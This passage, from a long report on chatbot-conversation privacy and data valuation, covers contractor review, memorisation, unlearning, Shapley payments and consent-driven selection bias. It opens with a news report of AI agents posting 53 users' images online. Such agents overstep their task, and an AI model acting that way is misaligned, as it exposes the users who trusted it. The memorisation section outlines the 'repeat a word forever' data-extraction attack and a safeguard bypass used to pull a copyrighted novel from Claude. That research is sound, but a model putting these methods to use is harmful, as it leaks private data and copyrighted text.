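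OpenAI wouldn't tell Reuters whether the pictures showed real people or when its agents posted them, according to *OpenAI says its rogue agents posted 53 ChatGPT users' images online* (Constantin, 2026). The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) adds that the 53 cases could mean 53 images or 53 users with several images each. OpenAI had removed account details and run its Privacy Filter, a program that strips out names, contact details and account numbers, but deleting a name from a photograph doesn't hide the face. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that data treated this way may still contain personal details.

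All the leaked images came from accounts whose data OpenAI could use for training. Geo News' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026) says these users had "authorised" this use, while Mills writes that they had not opted out. Only Mills's description is accurate for anyone who had never opened the data controls. OpenAI excludes business accounts by default, so the leak affected mainly people with personal accounts.

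OpenAI says it can't link the images back to accounts. That protects the users, but presumably also prevents OpenAI from warning them. Someone who uploaded a picture of a rash last spring can't find out whether it was one of the 53 images.

ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so even if each instance involved a different person, the leak affected about one in 17 million of them. That supports the view that leaks are rare, but the figure covers only what OpenAI had found by late September, and the company expected to spend months reviewing its agents' past activity.

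### Contractors who read chats

Far more users have probably had a chat read by a contractor than had an image leaked. Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) used leaked documents to show that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rating the replies. They check whether the chatbot answered the question and look for faults such as flattery, condescension and pretending to be human. They earn more than $50 an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

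Reviewers don't see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user above the prompt. The summary sometimes includes earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live, which could make the filter less effective. A question about divorce that wouldn't identify anyone by itself might do so if the summary also mentions a job at a village school and the name of the county.

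The filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context, according to OpenAI's page on it. OpenAI also acknowledged to 404 Media, which published Cox's report, that sensitive details get through, especially in shorter chats.

OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after the report came out. According to OpenAI's help article on consumer services, the opt-out that stops staff from reading chats to improve models also applies to outside service providers, so opting out should keep later chats from Project Lily's reviewers. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't "imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

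The two ChatGPT users who sued OpenAI that month allege that it misled them about how private their chats were, and that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360. OpenAI may respond as it did in a different privacy case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in August that the plaintiff had consented by accepting its terms and privacy policy, which tell users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. This argument may well succeed under American contract law, whether or not users knew what they had agreed to.

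European law is stricter about notice. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if a later recipient can't identify them. OpenAI therefore can't justify a missing notice in Europe on the grounds that contractors don't see usernames. Google already tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats, which suggests that giving notice isn't difficult. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review, for users who have its training setting on.

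A contractor who reads an anonymous account of a user's debts will probably never affect that user's life. The user may still object, as most people would to a stranger reading their diary. Tech Times UK notes that people often ask the chatbot to keep a secret. Damage is likely only if the contractor recognises someone or copies the text.

A company's opponents in a lawsuit can also obtain users' chats. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) describes a court order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified conversations to newspapers suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds. A court can order a company to produce any chat it has stored, so refusing to let chats be used for training reduces this risk only if the company also deletes those chats sooner, as Anthropic does.

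### Text that a model repeats

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it nearly word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. After a while it began to output training data instead. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, some of which included real people's contact details.

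More recent models can memorise whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. They recovered most of the book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 without bypassing safeguards, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4% of it.

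A model is less likely to reproduce a letter about a hospital bill, which appears once, than a famous novel, which appears in many places on the web. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, found that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A user is therefore much safer if the company removes duplicates and doesn't train on the same chat many times.

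How much a chat exposes also depends on how the company uses it. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) compared training methods for a coding assistant. When the researchers used examples to train a reward model and to train the assistant with that model's scores, the assistant was much less likely to memorise them than examples it learned to imitate directly. So a thumbs-up that only helps to train a reward model probably exposes less than a reply the company trains the assistant to imitate.

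Models can reproduce their post-training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted openly available models with only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models produced many examples that closely matched their post-training data. A search for matching wording would have missed roughly nine-tenths of them because small details had changed. The data came from published training sets rather than private chats. But if a model repeated the story of someone's divorce with a few words changed, friends might still recognise it.

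A model can't repeat a phone number that the company filtered out before training, but filters are much worse at hiding the other details that make a person recognisable. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone who already knew a few facts about a person could find their record in a filtered dataset and learn the rest. Microsoft's commercial filter failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical cases.

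In early 2021, users of the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda noticed real names and addresses in its replies. Scatter Lab had built the chatbot from private messages that about 600,000 people had submitted to the company's other apps. Luda partly chose its replies from a store of real messages, so this wasn't strictly memorisation. South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company and held that logging in to an app whose policy mentioned "new service development" was not consent.

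### Unpublished ideas

A scientist may care less about privacy than about getting credit for a discovery. Privacy filters don't protect that credit, because they remove the scientist's name but leave the idea in the training data.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

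Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't see them, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The first claim is puzzling because Anthropic's terms allow it to train on personal users' chats unless they opt out. The company may have meant only the model or the transcripts in question.

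A similar dispute arose over OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, published the same month. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (both 2026), OpenAI denies seeing the work and says Buckmaster's prompts in the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

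Neither case shows that a company's model learned an idea from a user's chat. Buckmaster's complaint is mainly about what people at OpenAI had heard, which no training setting could prevent. Groups working on the same problem often reach the same answer, and AI now lets companies search for answers quickly.

The researchers can't check the companies' denials because only the companies know what they trained on and who opened which files. A company could give an independent auditor its access logs and the date it stopped adding training data. Without such a check, researchers with unpublished results have good reason to opt out of training or to use an account whose contract rules it out. Copyright is little help to them because it protects the wording of a proof but not the idea.

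### When someone else buys the company

Someone who trusts one company with their chats may later find that another company owns those chats. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

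In early December, a buyer won the Character.ai platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will keep running and that user data will transfer to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

American bankruptcy law allows a company to sell customers' personal information if the sale is consistent with its privacy policy. If the policy forbids the sale, the court must appoint a privacy ombudsman before deciding whether to approve it. Many companies avoid these requirements by reserving the right to transfer data in a sale. Adults who told a Character.AI companion about an affair may therefore have legally agreed to the transfer of that information when they signed up.

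Turning off training wouldn't have kept those chats out of the sale, because the company sells what it has stored. Users can protect themselves only by deleting their chats before the original company transfers them, so they need to hear about the sale in time. A court could help by requiring the buyer to ask users again before training on their old conversations.

### Why a withdrawal can't reach a finished model

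The developer trains a model in many small steps, each of which slightly changes the model's internal numbers to better fit a batch of examples. Each step calculates θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·g(θₜ), where θ stands for all of these numbers, g is the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest, and η is a small constant that sets the size of the change.

Each training step is calculated from the model's current numbers, so it depends on all the steps before it. If a chat about a hospital bill is in batch ten, it slightly affects the calculation for every later batch. Reversing batch ten's change at the end of training therefore wouldn't produce the model that would have existed without the chat. To get that model, the developer would have to go back to the point just before batch ten and train again without the chat.

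A developer may be unable to find a user's chat once it has been de-identified. In its *EU privacy policy*, OpenAI promises to keep de-identified information in that form and not to try to re-identify it unless the law requires it. This protects privacy, but a user who changes their mind about training may have no way to show which record is theirs.

Researchers have looked for ways to remove data from a trained model with less computation than retraining all of it, which is called unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used their data. This removes the data completely, but a chatbot made of many small models would probably be much worse than one large one.

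Other methods adjust the finished model, for example by training it to make the unwanted text less probable. In *MUSE* (2024), Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight such methods on Harry Potter books and news articles. Most reduced the model's ability to repeat the text, but for all but one method, tests could still reveal a great deal about whether the text had been in the training data. The methods also often damaged the model's other abilities and worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, as they would at a company with hundreds of millions of users.

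Some of the forgotten material can also return. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of what they should have forgotten. Rounding the models' internal numbers, a common way to save memory, raised that to 83%.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) got a more lasting result by training a partly scrambled copy of a model on the answers of a model that had already unlearned something. At its strongest setting, this worked as well as retraining on filtered data, but it took 60% to 80% of the computing power that retraining would. No company would use that much computing power for one person's request, though a company might process a year's requests together.

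Removing one person's data from a training set can put someone else's privacy at risk. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) that models trained without some people's details could memorise other people's details instead.

A developer can limit each record's influence during training with a method called differential privacy. It ensures that the probability of any outcome with a given record in the training data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a tiny amount δ. Smaller values of ε give more protection. Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025, has an ε of 2, so any outcome is at most about 7.4 times as likely with the record as without it, ignoring δ. Google's tests found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from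 five years earlier. Each record is also a passage of 1,024 tokens, so someone who contributes many long chats gets less protection.

### Consent that people can take back

People who withdraw consent may want different things. For someone worried that a model will repeat their diagnosis, imperfect unlearning or a filter on the model's answers may be enough. Someone who doesn't want to have helped build a commercial product needs a model trained without their chats, even if it would behave identically to the original.

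The GDPR offers little protection to users who withdraw consent after their chats have been used for training, because withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful. A company that tells users they can change their mind at any time should therefore add that doing so won't undo training already done. It could also wait before training on new chats, as the European Data Protection Board suggests. A company that stores chats for five years could probably wait a few months before training on them.

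A withdrawal takes fuller effect when the company replaces its old models, provided it trains the new ones from scratch and without the withdrawn chats. If it trains the new models on the old ones' answers, the withdrawn chats may still have some influence.

A user who mistakenly allows training stands to lose more than one who mistakenly refuses it. Someone who refuses can agree next year, and the developer loses only some data in the meantime. Someone who finds the opt-out setting after two years can stop future use but can't remove the earlier chats from models that have already been trained. This is a strong reason for developers to ask before training on chats about illness, other people's secrets or unpublished work, but a much weaker one for chats about recipes.

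## What a conversation is worth

Someone deciding whether to accept these risks may want to know what their chats are worth to the company. They can't look up a market price, because companies get most conversations for free. Researchers have instead tried to calculate how much each contribution improves a model, and a few companies and research teams have paid for conversations.

### Two ways to value a contribution

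The simplest measure is removal value, or leave-one-out. A developer trains one model on everyone's conversations and another on everyone's except one person's, and that person's value is the difference in quality between the two models. If v(S) is the quality of a model trained on the conversations of a group S, and N is the group of all contributors, person i's removal value is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), where N∖{i} means everyone except i.

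The Shapley value comes from game theory. It is the average improvement a person brings over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. For n contributors, it is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that leaves out person i, and |S| is the number of people in the group. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly those people come before i. The last bracket is the value i adds by joining the group.

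Suppose A and B are patients who told the model about almost the same dispute with the same insurer, while C chats with it in Welsh. Training on A's conversations, B's, or both would raise the model's score on a quality test by 6 points, because the two sets are near-duplicates. C's conversations would add 4 points whether or not the others' are included, so training on all three users' conversations would raise the score by 10 points.

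If the developer leaves out A, the model still learns the same thing from B's conversations, so A has a removal value of 0. B's removal value is also 0 for the same reason, and C's is 4. To find the Shapley values, we have to go through all six orders of A, B and C.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
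| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The Shapley values add up to the full 10 points, while the removal values add up to only 4. Shapley values always add up to the full amount, and *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists this as one of their four basic properties. The other three are that equal contributors get equal amounts, people who add nothing get nothing, and values for separate tasks can be added together.

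A company that paid by removal value would pay for 4 points and get 6 for free, even though it would lose those 6 if A and B both left. Removal value shows whether a company can do without one particular person, but it's a poor way to divide money among everyone who contributed.

### Common and rare conversations

If 1,000 patients had the same dispute, each would have a removal value of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.006. C would still get 4, more than 600 times as much as any of them.

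To be valuable, a conversation has to be useful as well as rare. A page of random letters is unlike anything else in the data, but it teaches the model nothing. A conversation's value also depends on how the developer tests the model. If the developer tested it only in English, a user's Welsh conversations might be worth almost nothing.

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the number of contributors, I, is very large, one person's Shapley value is roughly (nᵢ/n̄) × cᵢ × (ln I)/I. In this formula, nᵢ is how much data the person supplies, n̄ is the average amount, and cᵢ measures how far the person's data differs from everyone else's in a way that improves the model. When the number of contributors grows from 1 million to 100 million, the value falls by a factor of 75.

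For someone whose conversations match the average mix, cᵢ is zero, leaving only a smaller remainder. If their conversations pull the model in the wrong direction, cᵢ is negative. Paying by this formula would therefore favour people who are unusual in a useful way. But the theory assumes that a model's quality depends on the mix of data and not the amount, so it leaves out the benefit of having more conversations, which ordinary users also provide.

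*Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes that some examples lose value faster than others as the dataset grows. A conversation that is among the most useful of a thousand may be among the least useful of a million. A fair price would therefore depend on the data the company already has, which users can't see.

One drawback of paying more for rare conversations is that the people who wrote them are often easier to identify. A detailed account of a rare disease, for example, is valuable partly because few people could have written it, which also narrows down who did.

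Shapley payments would also reward copying. If A opened a second account and submitted the same chats again, each of the three copies would get 2 points. A would then have 4 points and B only 2, though the model would be no better.

### Estimates for large models

An exact Shapley calculation requires a separate model for every possible group of contributors. For n contributors, that is 2ⁿ − 1 models, or 511 for nine people and more than a billion for 30. Removal value needs only one extra model per person, but a company with hundreds of millions of users couldn't afford that either. One person's effect would also be too small to distinguish from random differences between training runs.

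Researchers therefore use shortcuts, which *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) divides into approximations of the Shapley value that take less computation and substitute scores that need no training. One approximation samples a few joining orders instead of going through all of them. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses 64 random orders and a small stand-in model. This works for a handful of datasets, but with a million users even one order would involve a million groups.

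Another shortcut applies to alignment data. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that train a chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In theory, each source of pairs changes an answer's log-probability by a fixed amount, apart from a constant shared by all answers to the same request. A developer can therefore train one model per source and add the changes to work out how any combination of sources would have ranked the answers. The researchers did this for nine sources with nine training runs, instead of one for each of the 511 possible combinations. The results differed from those of real combined training by at most twice the typical difference between two runs on the same data.

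They then calculated Shapley values using three reward models. The results were broadly similar, but one model's scores set the ShareGPT conversations and one other source apart from the rest. The method still needs a training run for every source, so it could estimate what all the Welsh conversations are worth, or all the corrections to code, but not what each user is owed.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no extra training. In its simplest form, the method gives a passage credit at each training step that uses it, equal to η × (g₁ · g₂). As before, η sets the size of the step, and g₁ and g₂ are the directions in which the error rises fastest on the passage and on a test passage, respectively. The credit is positive if learning from the passage also reduces the error on the test passage, and negative if it raises it. The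 developer adds up the passage's credits from the whole run.

In a test on GPT-2, a small early language model, the estimated effect of a single training step was generally within 10% of the real one. About 16% of the training text had a negative value, and the model learned faster without it. If pay followed this measure, some contributors would have had negative pay because their text made the model worse. General text helped most early in training and text close to the test topic helped most later, so a user's pay could depend on when the company used their chat.

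The calculations now run on much larger models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that handles models with up to 110 billion parameters on four high-end chips. But each of its speed tests scored only 512 short passages, and a chatbot company would have to score hundreds of millions of conversations. *Local Shapley* (2026) suggests counting only the training examples relevant to a given prediction, which would leave fewer to score.

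### Choosing the measure

Faster estimates would be of limited use in deciding what to pay users if different methods gave different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven models. The methods are variously based on how examples change the model during training, the model's internal state, similar meaning, or shared words. The paper tests whether one method's scores can predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher.

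Guessing would be 50% accurate. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same type. For methods of different types, it passed 65% only when one compared meaning and the other compared words. The study compares the methods with one another, not with the results of retraining, so it doesn't show which method is right. But an expert hired by a company and one hired by a data union could easily disagree about who had contributed most. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

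Even an exact Shapley calculation requires someone to decide what a model trained on very little data is worth, as Diehl and Wilson (2025) point out in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. One widely available software package ignores groups of fewer than five examples by default. Suppose the developer in the example with A, B and C decided that one person's conversations were too few to train on, and gave any group of one a score of zero. A and B would then get 2⅔ points each and C would get 4⅔, raising C's share from 40% to 47%, although the finished model would be the same.

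Diehl and Wilson also show that a biased valuer can easily search through defensible choices like this one and pick whichever most favours a chosen group. A company that owed users money could do the same to pay less to those with the most expensive claims. An agreement to pay by Shapley value would therefore need to fix the test and the method in advance, and let outsiders check the results.

According to *Compensation Design* (2026), Parallel, a startup building a search engine for AI agents, pays publishers and other creators when agents use their work, based on an estimate of each source's Shapley value. An agent's answer presumably draws on a few identifiable sources, which makes the calculation much easier than dividing credit for a trained model among all its users.

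### Prices people have paid

Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for each ChatGPT history in their dataset, InVivoGPT, or about 1.1 cents per conversation. The average history covered almost two years of use. The fee was flat, so a person with the minimum of 100 conversations got 5 cents for each, and a person with 1,000 got half a cent.

Participants could earn another $3 for files such as uploaded images, $1 for their list of shared chats and $1 for a list of every answer they had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

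The researchers set the fee themselves and bought the data only for research, so a cent should not be treated as the market price of a conversation. People might ask for more if a company wanted to train a commercial model on the same chats. The figure also leaves out anyone who saw the $5 offer and decided it was too little.

New conversations cost more. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), researchers advertised on Meta's platforms in 2025 and offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. The user typed nothing in 59% of the conversations, which supports the worry that payment attracts filler. The researchers spent $264.35 on adverts and gift cards and got 102 conversations in which the user typed something, or about $2.59 each. Paying was still cheaper than an earlier round of adverts that offered no money, which produced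 only 55 such conversations for $199.74, or $3.63 each.

Annotators cost even more. OpenAI's Project Lily contractors earn $50 or more an hour, so a judgement that takes five minutes costs over $4, nearly 400 times as much as one of the InVivoGPT conversations. The company chooses the question and gets an answer from someone who follows its instructions, while a buyer of donated chats gets copies of conversations that people had already had for their own reasons.

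Researchers also sometimes pay participants extra for giving up privacy. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people in relationships with AI companions, paid $12 an hour for a questionnaire and $25 an hour for interviews, which took more of participants' time, effort and privacy.

### Discounts and royalties

The free tokens that OpenAI gives organisations for sharing their data are worth much more than a few cents. OpenAI started the offer in December 2024 and planned to end it after three months, but has kept it going. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a promotional price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. An organisation that used its full daily allowance of a million tokens on this model would save $4 to $20 a day, and one in the lower usage tiers would save $1 to $5.

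The saving per conversation depends on how many tokens the organisation uses. If it sends 5 million tokens a day to the larger models and shares all its traffic, OpenAI can train on all 5 million but gives away at most 1 million. The free tokens also cost OpenAI less than their list price if it normally sells tokens at a profit.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to models from many companies, offers a 1% discount to customers who let it use their prompts and the models' answers to improve its product. A customer who spends $20 a month would save 20 cents. The setting is off by default. OpenRouter says it has never sold or licensed prompt data.

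Anthropic runs a similar scheme for organisations that share sessions from its coding tool, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's help pages, participants received a discount until 31 July 2025. *About the Development Partner Program* now mentions no payment and presents sharing as a voluntary way to help improve Claude. Anthropic keeps the data for up to two years. Four weeks after the discount ended, the company announced that it would train on personal users' coding sessions unless those users opted out. There is no evidence that one decision led to the other, but a company has less reason to buy coding sessions when it can get many for free.

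These offers can't establish a single price. For the same kind of data, one company gives up to a 100% discount, another gives 1% and a third gives nothing. The offers probably reflect how much each company wants more customers, as well as how much it wants the data.

Some sellers of training data pay contributors royalties instead. *MM-Food-100K* (2025) describes a scheme run through Codatta, in which people contribute items to a food dataset and receive a share of the money whenever customers pay for products built on it. Buyers pay little at the start, so contributors carry more of the risk and earn nothing if the dataset doesn't sell. Such terms are uncommon in larger deals. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) examined 73 AI data transactions and found that only six mentioned sharing revenue with contributors.

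### A dollar each

If AI companies set aside $1 billion a year for a billion users whose conversations they train on, each user would get $1 a year. That wouldn't persuade many people to change a privacy setting. Tran and colleagues' respondents were, on average, only mildly willing to trade their chat history even for a $200-a-month subscription. Verifying accounts and sending payments could also use up much of the money.

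Whether a company owes users anything for their chats depends on the moral arguments for treating their data as work, not on how little each person's chats are worth. If those arguments succeed, the company owes the full amount, even if each user's share is tiny. Similarly, a company that overcharged a billion customers by a dollar each would have a billion dollars that didn't belong to it.

The example with A, B and C shows why individual payments are so small. It gave all 10 points to the users, although nobody can build the model without the developer. Including the developer changes the Shapley values to 6 for the developer, 2 for C, and 1 each for A and B. If 1,000 near-identical patients replace A and B, the developer gets almost all of the 6 points their conversations add, and the patients share about 0.006 between them.

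Now suppose the 1,000 patients could only join or refuse as a group. The group and the developer would each get 3 points. The conversations and the model are the same as before, but the patients' total share is about 500 times larger because the developer can no longer replace one patient with another. A Shapley value doesn't predict what anyone would negotiate, but this comparison suggests that a low individual price partly reflects how easily a company can replace each person, as well as how little their conversations teach the model.

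So the small average is a good reason not to send everyone a dollar, but it does little to show that users shouldn't be paid as a group. A billion dollars could fund a public collection of conversations, better models for languages that companies neglect, or more careful feedback from a small number of users. If half the pool went to the 1% of users who did the most useful work, those 10 million people would get $50 each and everyone else would get about 50 cents. Because the valuation methods disagree so much, it would be safer to pay the 10 million for tasks they had agreed to do than to search everyone's chats for the most valuable ones.

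The companies could instead spend the money on annotators. At $50 an hour, $1 billion buys 20 million hours of annotation. If those hours would improve the models more than a billion people's chats do, the companies have no commercial reason to pay that much for the chats.

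## How consent rules change whose conversations are used

A consent rule determines whose conversations a company can train on, as well as how many. If people who refuse want different things from a chatbot than people who agree, the company gets a distorted picture of its users. Statisticians call this selection bias. CERRE raised it as an objection to opt-in rules, but opt-out rules can cause it too.

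### Calculating the bias

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its users want the chatbot to say when it isn't sure of an answer. Let X be 1 for a user who wants this and 0 for one who doesn't. Let R be 1 if the company trains on that user's chats and 0 if it doesn't. The average of X over all users, E(X), is the share the company wants to know. The average of R is the inclusion rate, f.

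Among the users whose chats the company includes, the average of X is E(RX)/f, because multiplying by R drops everyone else from the sum. Subtracting the average for all users gives the bias:

E(RX)/f − E(X) = [E(RX) − f × E(X)]/f = Cov(R, X)/f

The covariance, Cov(R, X), measures how much R and X rise and fall together. It is negative if people who want the model to voice doubt are less likely than others to be in the data, and zero if they are equally likely to be in it.

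The table applies this to invented numbers.

| | Ordinary users | Privacy-minded users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Want the model to voice doubt | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| In the data under opt-out | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| In the data under opt-in | 20% | 4% | 16.8% |

Under the opt-out rule, 45.5% of the people in the data want the model to voice doubt, which is 2.5 points too low. Under the opt-in rule, the figure is 41.9%, which is 6.1 points too low. The covariance is closer to zero under opt-in (−0.010, against −0.022 under opt-out), but the bias is larger because the covariance is divided by a much lower inclusion rate.

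The bias would disappear if both groups refused at the same rate, even if that rate were 80%. The opt-in rule produces more bias in this example because ordinary users are five times as likely as privacy-minded ones to agree, whereas under opt-out they are only about 1.6 times as likely to stay in. A better opt-in request could narrow that gap. If half of the ordinary users and 35% of the privacy-minded ones agreed, the data would show 46.0%, slightly closer to the truth than under opt-out, with about half as many people.

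### Why more conversations don't help

If the company in the example had 1 million users, its opt-in data would cover 168,000 people, and the usual margin of error would be about a quarter of a percentage point. With 100 million users, the margin would shrink to about a fortieth of a point. The estimate would be 6.1 points too low in both cases, so the extra data would make people more confident in a wrong estimate. Meng (2018) calls this the Big Data Paradox in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*.

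Meng writes the same error as a product of three terms, ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ, where ρ is the correlation between being in the data and having the trait, f is the share of users in the data, and σ is how much the trait varies among users. The number of users appears in the formula only through f. In the example, a random sample of 67 users would typically come as close to the true 48% as the opt-in data from 16.8 million users.

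Covid vaccination surveys could be checked against health authorities' counts of people vaccinated. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000. By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of American adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau survey by 14. In India, an online survey with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate than a designed survey with 2,700, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023).

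*Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that Meng's measure covers only sampling bias, not other survey errors, and that it can't show whether a survey is good enough for tracking trends. The second point is useful for chatbots because a company may be able to learn from biased data whether users correct its new model more often than the old one, if the same sorts of people keep contributing. The bias is a bigger problem if the company wants to know how often a model should voice doubt.

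### What medical records show

No chatbot company appears to have published a comparison between users who allow training and users who refuse it. Medical researchers often want to reuse patients' records, so they have studied a similar choice for decades. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of who agrees to such reuse.

Only one of these studies tested both rules. Australian researchers wanted to link children's vaccination and hospital records to monitor vaccine safety. They randomly divided 1,129 mothers into two groups and wrote to them. Mothers in the first group had to reply if they agreed, and 21.3% did. In the second group they had to reply only if they objected, and 95.6% stayed in.

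Under the opt-in rule, mothers aged 40 or over were about four times as likely to agree as those under 25. Women with a university education were more than three times as likely to agree as those who had left school by about 16, and women in the highest income group were twice as likely as those in the lowest. The researchers found no significant differences by age, education or income under the opt-out rule. But only 25 mothers opted out, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences, and the researchers didn't test whether the bias differed between the two rules. Even so, this is the best direct evidence that asking people to opt in can skew a dataset.

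Asking by post may have been part of the Australian researchers' difficulty. Across the opt-in studies in the review, an average of 56.5% of people agreed when researchers wrote to them, 85.5% when someone asked them in person or by phone, and 90.3% when the question was part of registration or intake. The studies involved different patients, so the way people were asked may not explain the whole gap. But a question at sign-up is much more like a registration form than a letter, so a chatbot company that asked every new user to choose might get much less lopsided data than the Australian researchers did.

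But a high rate of consent doesn't guarantee a representative sample. In New Zealand, about 90% of women with invasive breast cancer agreed to join a register. The cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 3% of the women who consented and 13% of those who didn't. The figure for all the women was therefore about 4%, so a researcher using only the register would have underestimated it by about a quarter. De Man and colleagues note that some of the missing women may never have been asked, so an opt-in rule can also lose people because staff forget to ask or think it's a bad time.

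### When people hear about an opt-out

Opt-out rules appear to cause little bias in these studies because so few people opt out. If 5% of users opt out and they differ from the rest by 20 percentage points on some question, the bias is only one point. But the share who opt out can change quickly, and the bias would change with it.

Patients in England can stop the National Health Service from sharing their records for research and planning. In 2021 the government announced a new database of family doctors' records, and campaigners urged people to opt out. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, found that the share of patients who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97% that June, an increase of more than 1.3 million people. By the end of the month, 6.37% of people in their thirties had opted out, compared with 2.77% of those aged 90 or over. The rate was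 11.35% in Oldham and 2.31% in Doncaster.

The same could happen to a chatbot company after a scandal. In the invented example, 60% of privacy-minded users stay in under the opt-out rule, perhaps because many have never heard of the setting. If a news story made all of them aware of it and only 10% stayed in, the data would show 41.0%, slightly worse than under opt-in. So an opt-out rule may produce more representative data partly because people don't know they can opt out, which also makes it hard for the company to claim that they agreed.

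Opting out can also distort the relationship between two traits. Tazare and colleagues simulated 10 million people among whom anxiety and a rare cancer were unrelated. When both conditions affected whether someone opted out, the remaining records could show a link that didn't exist. Similarly, a developer might find in chat data that people who ask about their health prefer long answers, when the pattern appears only because of who opted out.

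### Who sells and who donates

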